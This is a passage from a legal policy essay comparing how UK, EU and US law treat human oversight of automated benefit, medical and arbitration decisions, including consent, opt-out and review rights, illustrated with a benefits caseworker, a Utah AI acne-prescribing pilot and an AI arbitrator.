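Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, distinguishes two roles for human review. A review can prevent a decision from being solely automated, or it can be a safeguard people are entitled to after an automated decision. An agency with few staff may have to choose between them.

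The official with eighty files to review in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If the agency automated the stops and one claimant in ten asked for a person to look again, she would have eight files a day and an hour for each. The claimant with the letter would do much better if he asked. Someone who didn't open the notice, or was too ill to reply, would do worse, because nobody would have looked at his file. Michigan's fraud system harmed people partly through notices they never saw.

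The numbers are invented, but they show why "a person reviews every case" can be the weaker protection. The agency could also combine the two by having staff keep reviewing the files most likely to be wrong and giving every claimant the right to a second look, whether or not the law counts the first decision as automated. Article 22C does not prevent an agency from offering the safeguards voluntarily.

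### The duty of officials to inform themselves

British officials are subject to public law as well as data protection law. Public law applies whether or not a decision counts as automated, so its protection remains when an agency adds a person to the process.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies a rule from a dispute about schools. Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, which don't select pupils by ability. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question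 and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary had not properly informed himself, because he had not found out whether the council could select pupils adequately without the teachers' help.

The caseworker needs the letter to decide whether this man is entitled to his money. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, officials should also examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, and should examine it more closely the more they rely on it.

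That would be a demanding duty, but judges enforce it cautiously. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to investigate. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because once an official relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

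The man with the letter would have a fairly strong case on either approach, because the letter explains the only suspicious deposit and was already in his file. A claimant who had no such letter and complained only that the caseworker didn't know how often the score was wrong would depend much more on judges agreeing with Huq. As far as Huq's argument shows, no court has yet had to decide the point.

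Other public-law rules are closer to the idea of real authority. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, points out that officials may not hand over to someone else a decision that Parliament has given to them. A court once found that a home secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. Officials may take advice, so long as the adviser does not dictate the decision. Sales suggests that using automated systems could be lawful where an official can show real oversight, the authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data. These conditions are nearly the same as those in the European regulators' guidelines, but Sales applies them to officials who hold discretionary powers, not only to those who want to stay outside the rules on automation.

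He would have courts check whether the official considered four matters:

- whether the system's inputs have a justifiable connection to the purpose of the decision;
- how accurate the system is in live use;
- how much the factors outside the algorithm matter;
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

The missed appointment is an example of the last one. Missed appointments may predict ineligibility across thousands of claimants, but this one may mean nothing if the bus route closed. Sales also thinks human decision-makers may be particularly important as a "safety-valve" in welfare and social housing, where a rigid result can deprive someone of their livelihood. His lecture is a useful indication of how a senior judge would approach such a case, though it does not bind any court.

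Sales's argument implies that data protection law might allow the automated office's software to stop payments without human involvement, even if public law forbade it because the statute gave the decision to an official.

### What Parliament's committee wants

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered these rules inadequate. In a statement accompanying its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it called for stronger UK GDPR rules and more clarity about when the safeguards apply, and repeated that a human's mere presence is not enough.

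According to Crick, the Committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. This is stricter than asking whether she had the authority to disagree. It is perhaps also stricter than asking whether she read the file, because a caseworker who reads every page after seeing a score of 87 may read them all with suspicion. Asking her to judge the case before seeing the output would not necessarily satisfy the Committee either, since people in the heart-sound trial still gave way to the AI after judging first.

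The full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also found that people often do not know when AI has affected a decision about them. The Committee therefore wants organisations to disclose when and how they use AI systems that can significantly affect people. It also wants developers to bear more responsibility, and accuses them of passing liability to the less powerful organisations that use their products. Making developers more responsible would help an agency whose supplier won't explain what the score leaves out.

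None of this is law. The government had two months to respond and, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, made no commitments by the deadline.

### The AI Act's overseer

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act bases its main duties on how risky a system is, and those duties still apply when a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, which covers the caseworker's score.

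Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. She must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations to human decision-makers. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

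These duties would improve the eighty-file office. The agency would have to tell the caseworker what the score omits, and lawyers could argue that six minutes per file is not the "necessary support". But Article 14 mainly concerns what she is able to do. Because knowing about automation bias doesn't remove it, she might still follow every score after the agency had trained her, warned her about the bias and given her a working override, and the agency could still comply. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, addressed flawed assumptions about oversight in a non-binding 2025 report, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

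Under Article 6(3), a developer can avoid the high-risk duties if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The developer makes this judgment itself and has to document it before selling the system.

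The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a score that predicts from a man's records whether he still qualifies is a profile. The agency's supplier could not avoid this rule by arguing that the score only helps the caseworker prepare a decision. The rule is sensible because, without it, every developer of decision support could claim that its product influences nothing, since a person makes the final decision.

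Tools that don't profile anyone can still do harm. A program that sorts incoming post performs a narrow procedural task, but if it files the sister's letter under another claimant's name, the caseworker won't see it and will stop the payments, however carefully she reads the rest of the file.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, claimants in the EU have to rely on the GDPR and national law. The delay also gives companies time to decide who the overseer will be. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion column *AI's human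 in the loop means you* that nobody has said who this person is or how exactly to comply.

### Software that a doctor can check

American medical law offers another version of the bargain in which a person's involvement replaces an outside safeguard. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress exempted some decision support for health professionals, which can therefore reach doctors without FDA review. The software must meet four conditions:

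- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it.

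A program that compares a patient's record with a published guideline and lists treatments, with the relevant passages, could qualify for the exemption. A program that marks tumours on mammograms could not qualify, even if a radiologist checks its results carefully. A program that gives the same treatment recommendations directly to patients could not qualify either, because the exemption relies on a professional's ability to judge them.

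The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software uses, how its algorithm works and how they tested it. It doubts that professionals have time to independently review recommendations for urgent decisions. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

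Checking whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation is much better than checking whether a doctor is present. But the test depends on what the developer intends and provides, not on what doctors do with it. The skin doctors had sources they could review, and the sources seem to have misled some of them. The software would still be exempt if a busy doctor never opened its sources.

The exemption does not cover benefits, but a similar rule would treat the two offices differently because of what their screens show. In the eight-file office, the screen lists the records that raised the score, so the software might be exempt. In the eighty-file office, the caseworker sees only a number, so a regulator would have to examine the software first. If the developer added the list of records, that software could become exempt too, even though the caseworker would still have six minutes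 per file and no time to use the list.

### The same click under each test

Suppose the caseworker with eighty files opens the score, sees 87 and stops the payments without reading the letter. The table compares the tests by applying each one to her decision, although no country has them all.

| Test | Her case | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1), as regulators and the Amsterdam court read it | Probably solely automated, and forbidden unless an exception applies | Conduct: whether she considered the case |
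| The SCHUFA ruling | The score may itself be the decision | Conduct across many files: how strongly staff rely on scores |
| UK Article 22A | Probably solely automated, so the claimant gets the safeguards | Conduct, unless ministers define it otherwise |
| UK test for the intelligence services | A human decision | Formal power: whether she had an opportunity to influence it |
| The *Tameside* duty | Possibly unlawful, because she lacked central information | Conduct: what she and her agency found out |
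| AI Act Article 14 | Compliant if she has the training, information and power to disregard the score | Mainly power and ability |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | High-risk whatever she does | The tool's purpose and whether it profiles people |
| US clinical exemption, by analogy | Not exempt, because she sees only a number | Ability to check, as the developer designed it |

In the eight-file office, she reads the file, finds no letter and stops the payments of a man whose score is also 87. She counts as the decision-maker under the GDPR guidelines and the British test, so he loses the extra safeguards but has had a proper review. The SCHUFA ruling might still protect him if that office stops payments in nearly every case with a high score. The AI Act's main advantage for claimants is that it would apply as before, so the agency gains nothing by exaggerating her role.

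The tests that examine conduct are better at catching a sign-off given without real review, but someone has to prove what the caseworker did. The agency holds the proof in its records of how long she had each file open and which documents she looked at. Sales notes that British judges reviewing official decisions do not usually order disclosure of documents or hear oral evidence, and rely instead on the authority's duty to explain itself candidly. An inspector can check for training and an override button before anyone is harmed, whereas a claimant has to suspect that something went wrong with his own file. If nobody told him there was a score, he has no reason to ask whether the caseworker looked at anything else.

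## How the law treats consent, opting out and access to a human

If an agency does tell a claimant about the score, the law may also give him a say in how it is used. It may require his consent before the agency uses the score, let him opt out, or let him ask for a person to review the decision afterwards. If he does nothing, the agency can't use the score under a consent rule but can under an opt-out rule, and under a right of review the decision stands.

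### Consent under the GDPR

Article 22(2)(c) of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if the person it concerns has explicitly consented. Explicit consent requires a clear statement, such as a signature or an answer to a direct question, so an organisation can't infer it from silence. The person must know what they are agreeing to, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Even after consenting, they can still have a human step in, give their own view and contest the result.

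Consent also has to be free. One of the GDPR's recitals, the notes that explain its articles, warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if a public authority is asking. European data protection regulators are almost as strict about employers in their 2020 guidelines on consent, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. They do allow exceptions, such as when a film crew is coming to part of an office and the employer asks the staff who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming.

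At a benefits office, an equivalent alternative to the software would be a caseworker's decision that arrived just as quickly. If the caseworker took eight weeks and the software took eight minutes, a claimant without savings could hardly refuse the software, and his consent would probably be invalid.

Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so the agency doesn't have to ask for consent if the caseworker is meaningfully involved. It still needs a legal basis for using the claimant's data, but a public body can usually find one in a statute.

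The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in the data half of its digital omnibus package. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The draft would replace this with a list of cases in which organisations may make such decisions, and explicit consent would remain one of them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The AI half of the package became law in July 2026, but the data half has moved more slowly. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, shows that governments were still negotiating it then, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said in June that the two halves had "diverged sharply". The data half does not appear to have become law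 since, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### Opting out in California

California gives consumers a right to opt out of some automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers decisions about housing, lending, education, healthcare and work, but it applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it doesn't apply to a public benefits agency.

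A large landlord whose own software scores rental applications must tell applicants about the software beforehand and let them opt out. If an applicant opts out after the software has started on her application, the landlord has 15 business days to stop using it on that application.

But the landlord can avoid this duty by involving a human reviewer. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the rules do not cover a decision if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other information, and has the authority to change the result. An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered software that substantially facilitates a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The final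 rules leave out this category, which describes the caseworker's score almost exactly.

The landlord can also refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Employers and schools have another exception for software that only assesses how well an applicant would perform, as long as the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that allocates work or sets pay.

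In effect, a business such as a landlord chooses which protection the applicant gets. If it finds opt-outs inconvenient, it can train a reviewer or set up an appeal instead. Either may serve her better than an opt-out she never hears about, but she can no longer insist that the landlord assess her application without the software.

### Colorado and the US federal government

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the state's attorney general must issue rules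 on the law's disclosure requirements by then.

Colorado's law requires the organisation using the tool to give notice beforehand, explain its decision in plain language, let people correct their data, offer meaningful human review and keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. It gives people no general right to refuse the tool. Still, its test of material influence suits decision support much better than California's test, because a score can influence a person's decision. Adding a reviewer would therefore do little to help an organisation escape the law.

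Colorado's older privacy law does include an opt-out, and its rules distinguish three degrees of human involvement. People can opt out of profiling for important decisions if no human is involved, or if a human reviews the output without meaningfully considering it, as in the office with eighty files a day. If the human does consider it meaningfully and can change the outcome, the organisation may refuse the opt-out but has to explain why.

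Federal rules on AI have shifted from opt-outs towards appeals. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights, where practicable, and choose a human alternative. The White House gave the example of airport face recognition, which travellers would be able to decline without losing their place in the queue. Agencies did not have to offer the choice if they used the AI solely to detect fraud, so a benefits agency might have avoided the duty by describing its AI as a fraud check. A new memorandum replaced these instructions in April 2025. It dropped the general duty to offer an opt-out, and now requires agencies using high-impact AI to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

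### Asking for a person after the decision

A right to refuse beforehand and a right to contest afterwards protect people against different things. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the software decides 90 files in 100 correctly and a caseworker decides 80 correctly. A claimant who opts out without knowing anything about his own case doubles his risk of a wrong decision, from 10% to 20%. He should opt out if he knows that the deposit in his account needs explaining and that the software can't read his sister's letter about it, but he may not know what the software reads.

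A right to contest lets a person wait for the result and object only if it is wrong, but it doesn't help those who don't object. Suppose the software wrongly stops payments to 100 people, 30 of them ask for a human review, and the reviewer corrects 24 of those cases. The other 76 remain without money they are owed, and the 24 went without it while they waited. The reviewer also usually knows what the software decided, unlike a caseworker who decides from scratch, and may be influenced by it, as the doctors were in the heart-sound trial.

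The claimant needs to know how the agency reached a decision in order to contest it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If the benefits agency told the man that his score would have been 50 without the undeclared deposit, he would know which letter to send.

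The AI Act contains another right to an explanation, which covers the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies even if a person made the decision using the system's output. But it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice people can't use it until December 2027 either.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, also covers decision support. Countries that join must ensure that people affected by certain AI systems get enough information to contest decisions that those systems made or "substantially informed", and where appropriate to contest the use of the system itself. They must also provide an effective way to complain. The convention leaves the details to each country and does not create a general right to refuse AI. Even people with legal rights may not know where to complain. In Britain,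 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators handle some harms from AI but none coordinates them, so some people get no redress.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows what consent can look like when the person deciding is also the person affected. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults there. According to *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026), patients verify their identity, give informed consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. They can message a doctor through the app at no extra cost.

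Patients who refuse the AI see a human clinician instead. *4.99美元的AI医生* (王, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the pilot, reports that a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300 and that the average wait in Utah is 61 days. Nolla's discounted price is $4.99 a month, or about $60 a year. Most people with mild acne can wait, see a family doctor or buy something at a pharmacy, so their use of Nolla is voluntary in a fairly strong sense. It would be less voluntary for someone with a painful condition who couldn't afford a visit.

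The AI handles a narrow range of cases. 王 reports that it rates acne from 0 to 5 and chooses among eight treatments that patients apply to the skin. It passes patients to a human clinician if their acne rates above 3.5, they are pregnant or breastfeeding, or they have severe liver or kidney disease.

How much human review patients get depends on when they join. For the first 100, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, doctors check a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human. A patient in the third stage could therefore press the same button and pay the same price as one in the first, without being sure that a doctor had approved the cream. Patients can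 give informed consent only if Nolla tells them which stage they are in.

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no serious adverse events. These conditions are sensible, but the first stage's 100 patients are a small sample. If the true rate of serious events were 3 in 100, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that stage. And if the doctors see the AI's prescription before forming their own view, they may sometimes agree out of deference.

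The later sampling is better at finding recurring faults than at protecting any one patient. Suppose the AI issues 300 prescriptions a month and 3 are unsuitable. A 10% sample would miss all three in about 73% of months, but if this continued for six months, the chance of missing every unsuitable prescription would be about 15%. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned in May, before this pilot began, of schemes in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Occasional review may be enough for low-risk creams. But Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to extend the approach to infections and influenza, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and a missed case could matter much more there.

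王 worries that the user terms could take away Nolla's responsibility for its prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids terms that limit Nolla's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and Nolla has to submit its terms to the state before it starts. The agreement also bars Nolla from selling patients' data. 王's other worry, that the $4.5 million Nolla has raised in early funding might not cover a serious claim, is harder to dismiss.

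The public's say in the scheme has been limited but seems to be growing. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it learned of an earlier pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, only after the state had signed the agreement. The head of the state's AI office told KSL that members of the board helped develop the acne pilot.

### An AI that drafts arbitration awards

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside court, offers a stronger form of consent because both sides have to agree. It launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that two parties can argue entirely in writing. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and signs.

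The party responding to a claim has ten business days to agree to use the AI arbitrator. If it declines, a case already due to go to arbitration at the American Arbitration Association follows the ordinary process, and the claimant gets back the $2,500 filing fee. Refusing therefore has no direct cost, but the parties lose the expected savings. The association's *AI Arbitrator* puts these at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. These early results fall short of the 40–50% time saving projected in a forecast reported by Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, which had cases taking 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75.

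Once both parties have joined, they must both agree to leave, unless the association decides that the case doesn't suit the platform or a third party is involved. After the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical and arithmetical errors, but not to reconsider the outcome.

The human arbitrator has full formal authority because she can rewrite any part of the AI's draft, but it is difficult to tell from outside how much real authority she has. The parties check the AI's summaries of their claims and evidence, which should catch some mistakes, but they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They therefore can't tell from the final award whether she signed the draft unchanged after ten minutes or spent two days on it. The AI also selects her from the association's list, although a party can object on grounds such as bias.

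Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* points out that the safeguard depends on how closely arbitrators examine the case material itself. It also raises the question of how they can check the output properly without losing the time the tool is meant to save. The association could test how much the AI's draft influences arbitrators by asking some of them to decide old cases without it.

Two construction companies with lawyers can probably judge this bargain for themselves. But the rules let parties agree to the process in advance, so a large builder could put the AI arbitrator into its standard contract. A small subcontractor that needs the work may have less choice about signing.

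### How much a "yes" should count

The argument for relying on consent is that it respects people's choices. Two patients with the same acne can reasonably want different things. One wants a cheap cream today, and the other wants to talk to someone about how her skin makes her feel. Requiring a doctor for every prescription in Utah would give the first patient a safeguard she doesn't want and might not be able to afford, while the second would lose the chance to talk to a person if the state moved all acne care to the AI. Consent lets both have what they prefer, as long as human care remains available.

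The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that this model asks too much of individuals. People rarely read privacy notices and struggle to understand the ones they do read. Even a careful and well-informed person deals with too many organisations to manage each one. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site she visited. The harm also often comes later, when someone combines data that seemed harmless separately. A claimant who shares his bank records to speed up one claim can't foresee what a model will infer from his pharmacy payments three years later.

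Solove also points out that if the law forbids uses of data that people would have accepted, it takes away choices in order to protect their ability to choose. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposes giving most privacy consent only a limited effect. Organisations could act on it, but they would still owe people duties, such as loyalty and avoiding unreasonable risk. Utah's agreement partly works this way, since accepting an AI prescription doesn't waive a patient's right to sue over it.

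Asking for consent can also put pressure on people who refuse. Suppose a benefits agency offers faster payment to anyone who lets its software read their bank account. Of 1,000 claimants, 100 have undeclared income. If 800 of the 900 honest claimants accept, and 20 of the 100 with undeclared income do, then 80 of the 180 who refuse have undeclared income, or 44%, compared with 10% of all claimants. An agency that noticed this could treat refusal as a warning sign, even though most of those who refused were honest. California forbids businesses to retaliate against consumers for using their privacy rights. Without a similar rule, the right to opt out of a benefits score would give claimants little protection.

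In *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse the use of AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning. They give three kinds of reason a patient might have for refusing. First, doctors help patients work out what they want and act on it, and a patient may not want software in that relationship. Second, AI systems can be biased and hard to understand. Third, patients may reasonably worry about how these systems will affect healthcare and society, even if their own diagnosis is sound. Because of this third reason, a hospital couldn't answer every refusal by proving that its AI is accurate.

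Ploug and Holm argue that, to contest a diagnosis, patients need to know how the AI system uses data, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how it and the doctor divide the work. They also defend a right to a second opinion, which they think an independent AI system could sometimes provide. This fits the evidence that a second model may be a better check than a doctor on written cases, but an AI second opinion would not satisfy a patient who objects to AI itself.

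The main objection to Ploug and Holm's proposal is cost. If one patient in a hundred refuses AI diagnosis, a hospital has to keep doctors who can diagnose without it and give them enough practice to maintain their skill. Other patients help pay for that. The patient who refuses may also get a worse diagnosis, but competent adults are already allowed to refuse life-saving treatment. A harder question is how good the human alternative has to be. A right to wait four months for a doctor who is out of practice would technically meet the proposal but serve few of its purposes. Unaided doctors may become unable to match AI as it improves, so a more realistic rule would require the hospital to keep them at least as good as they were before it introduced AI, and to tell patients how their diagnoses compare with the AI's.

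### The professional who declines

These rights to consent, opt out and contest belong to the person a decision is about, so they do not protect a caseworker or doctor who would rather work without the tool. Under California's rules, a landlord's employee may be able to opt out of software that another landlord uses to score her own rental application, but she has no right to ignore the software her employer tells her to use on other people's applications.

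The AI Act's rule that an overseer must be able to set a high-risk system aside comes closest to protecting a caseworker who sets aside an AI system's score. But the rule does not expressly forbid her manager from giving her a poor review for doing so too often. General employment law might protect her if she refused to do something unlawful, but probably not if she simply distrusted the score.

An opt-out for claimants could indirectly protect the decision-maker. If a claimant had a right to keep the AI score off his file and exercised it, she would have to decide without the score, and her manager could hardly mark her down for doing so. On her other files, her freedom to decline the score would still depend on her employer.
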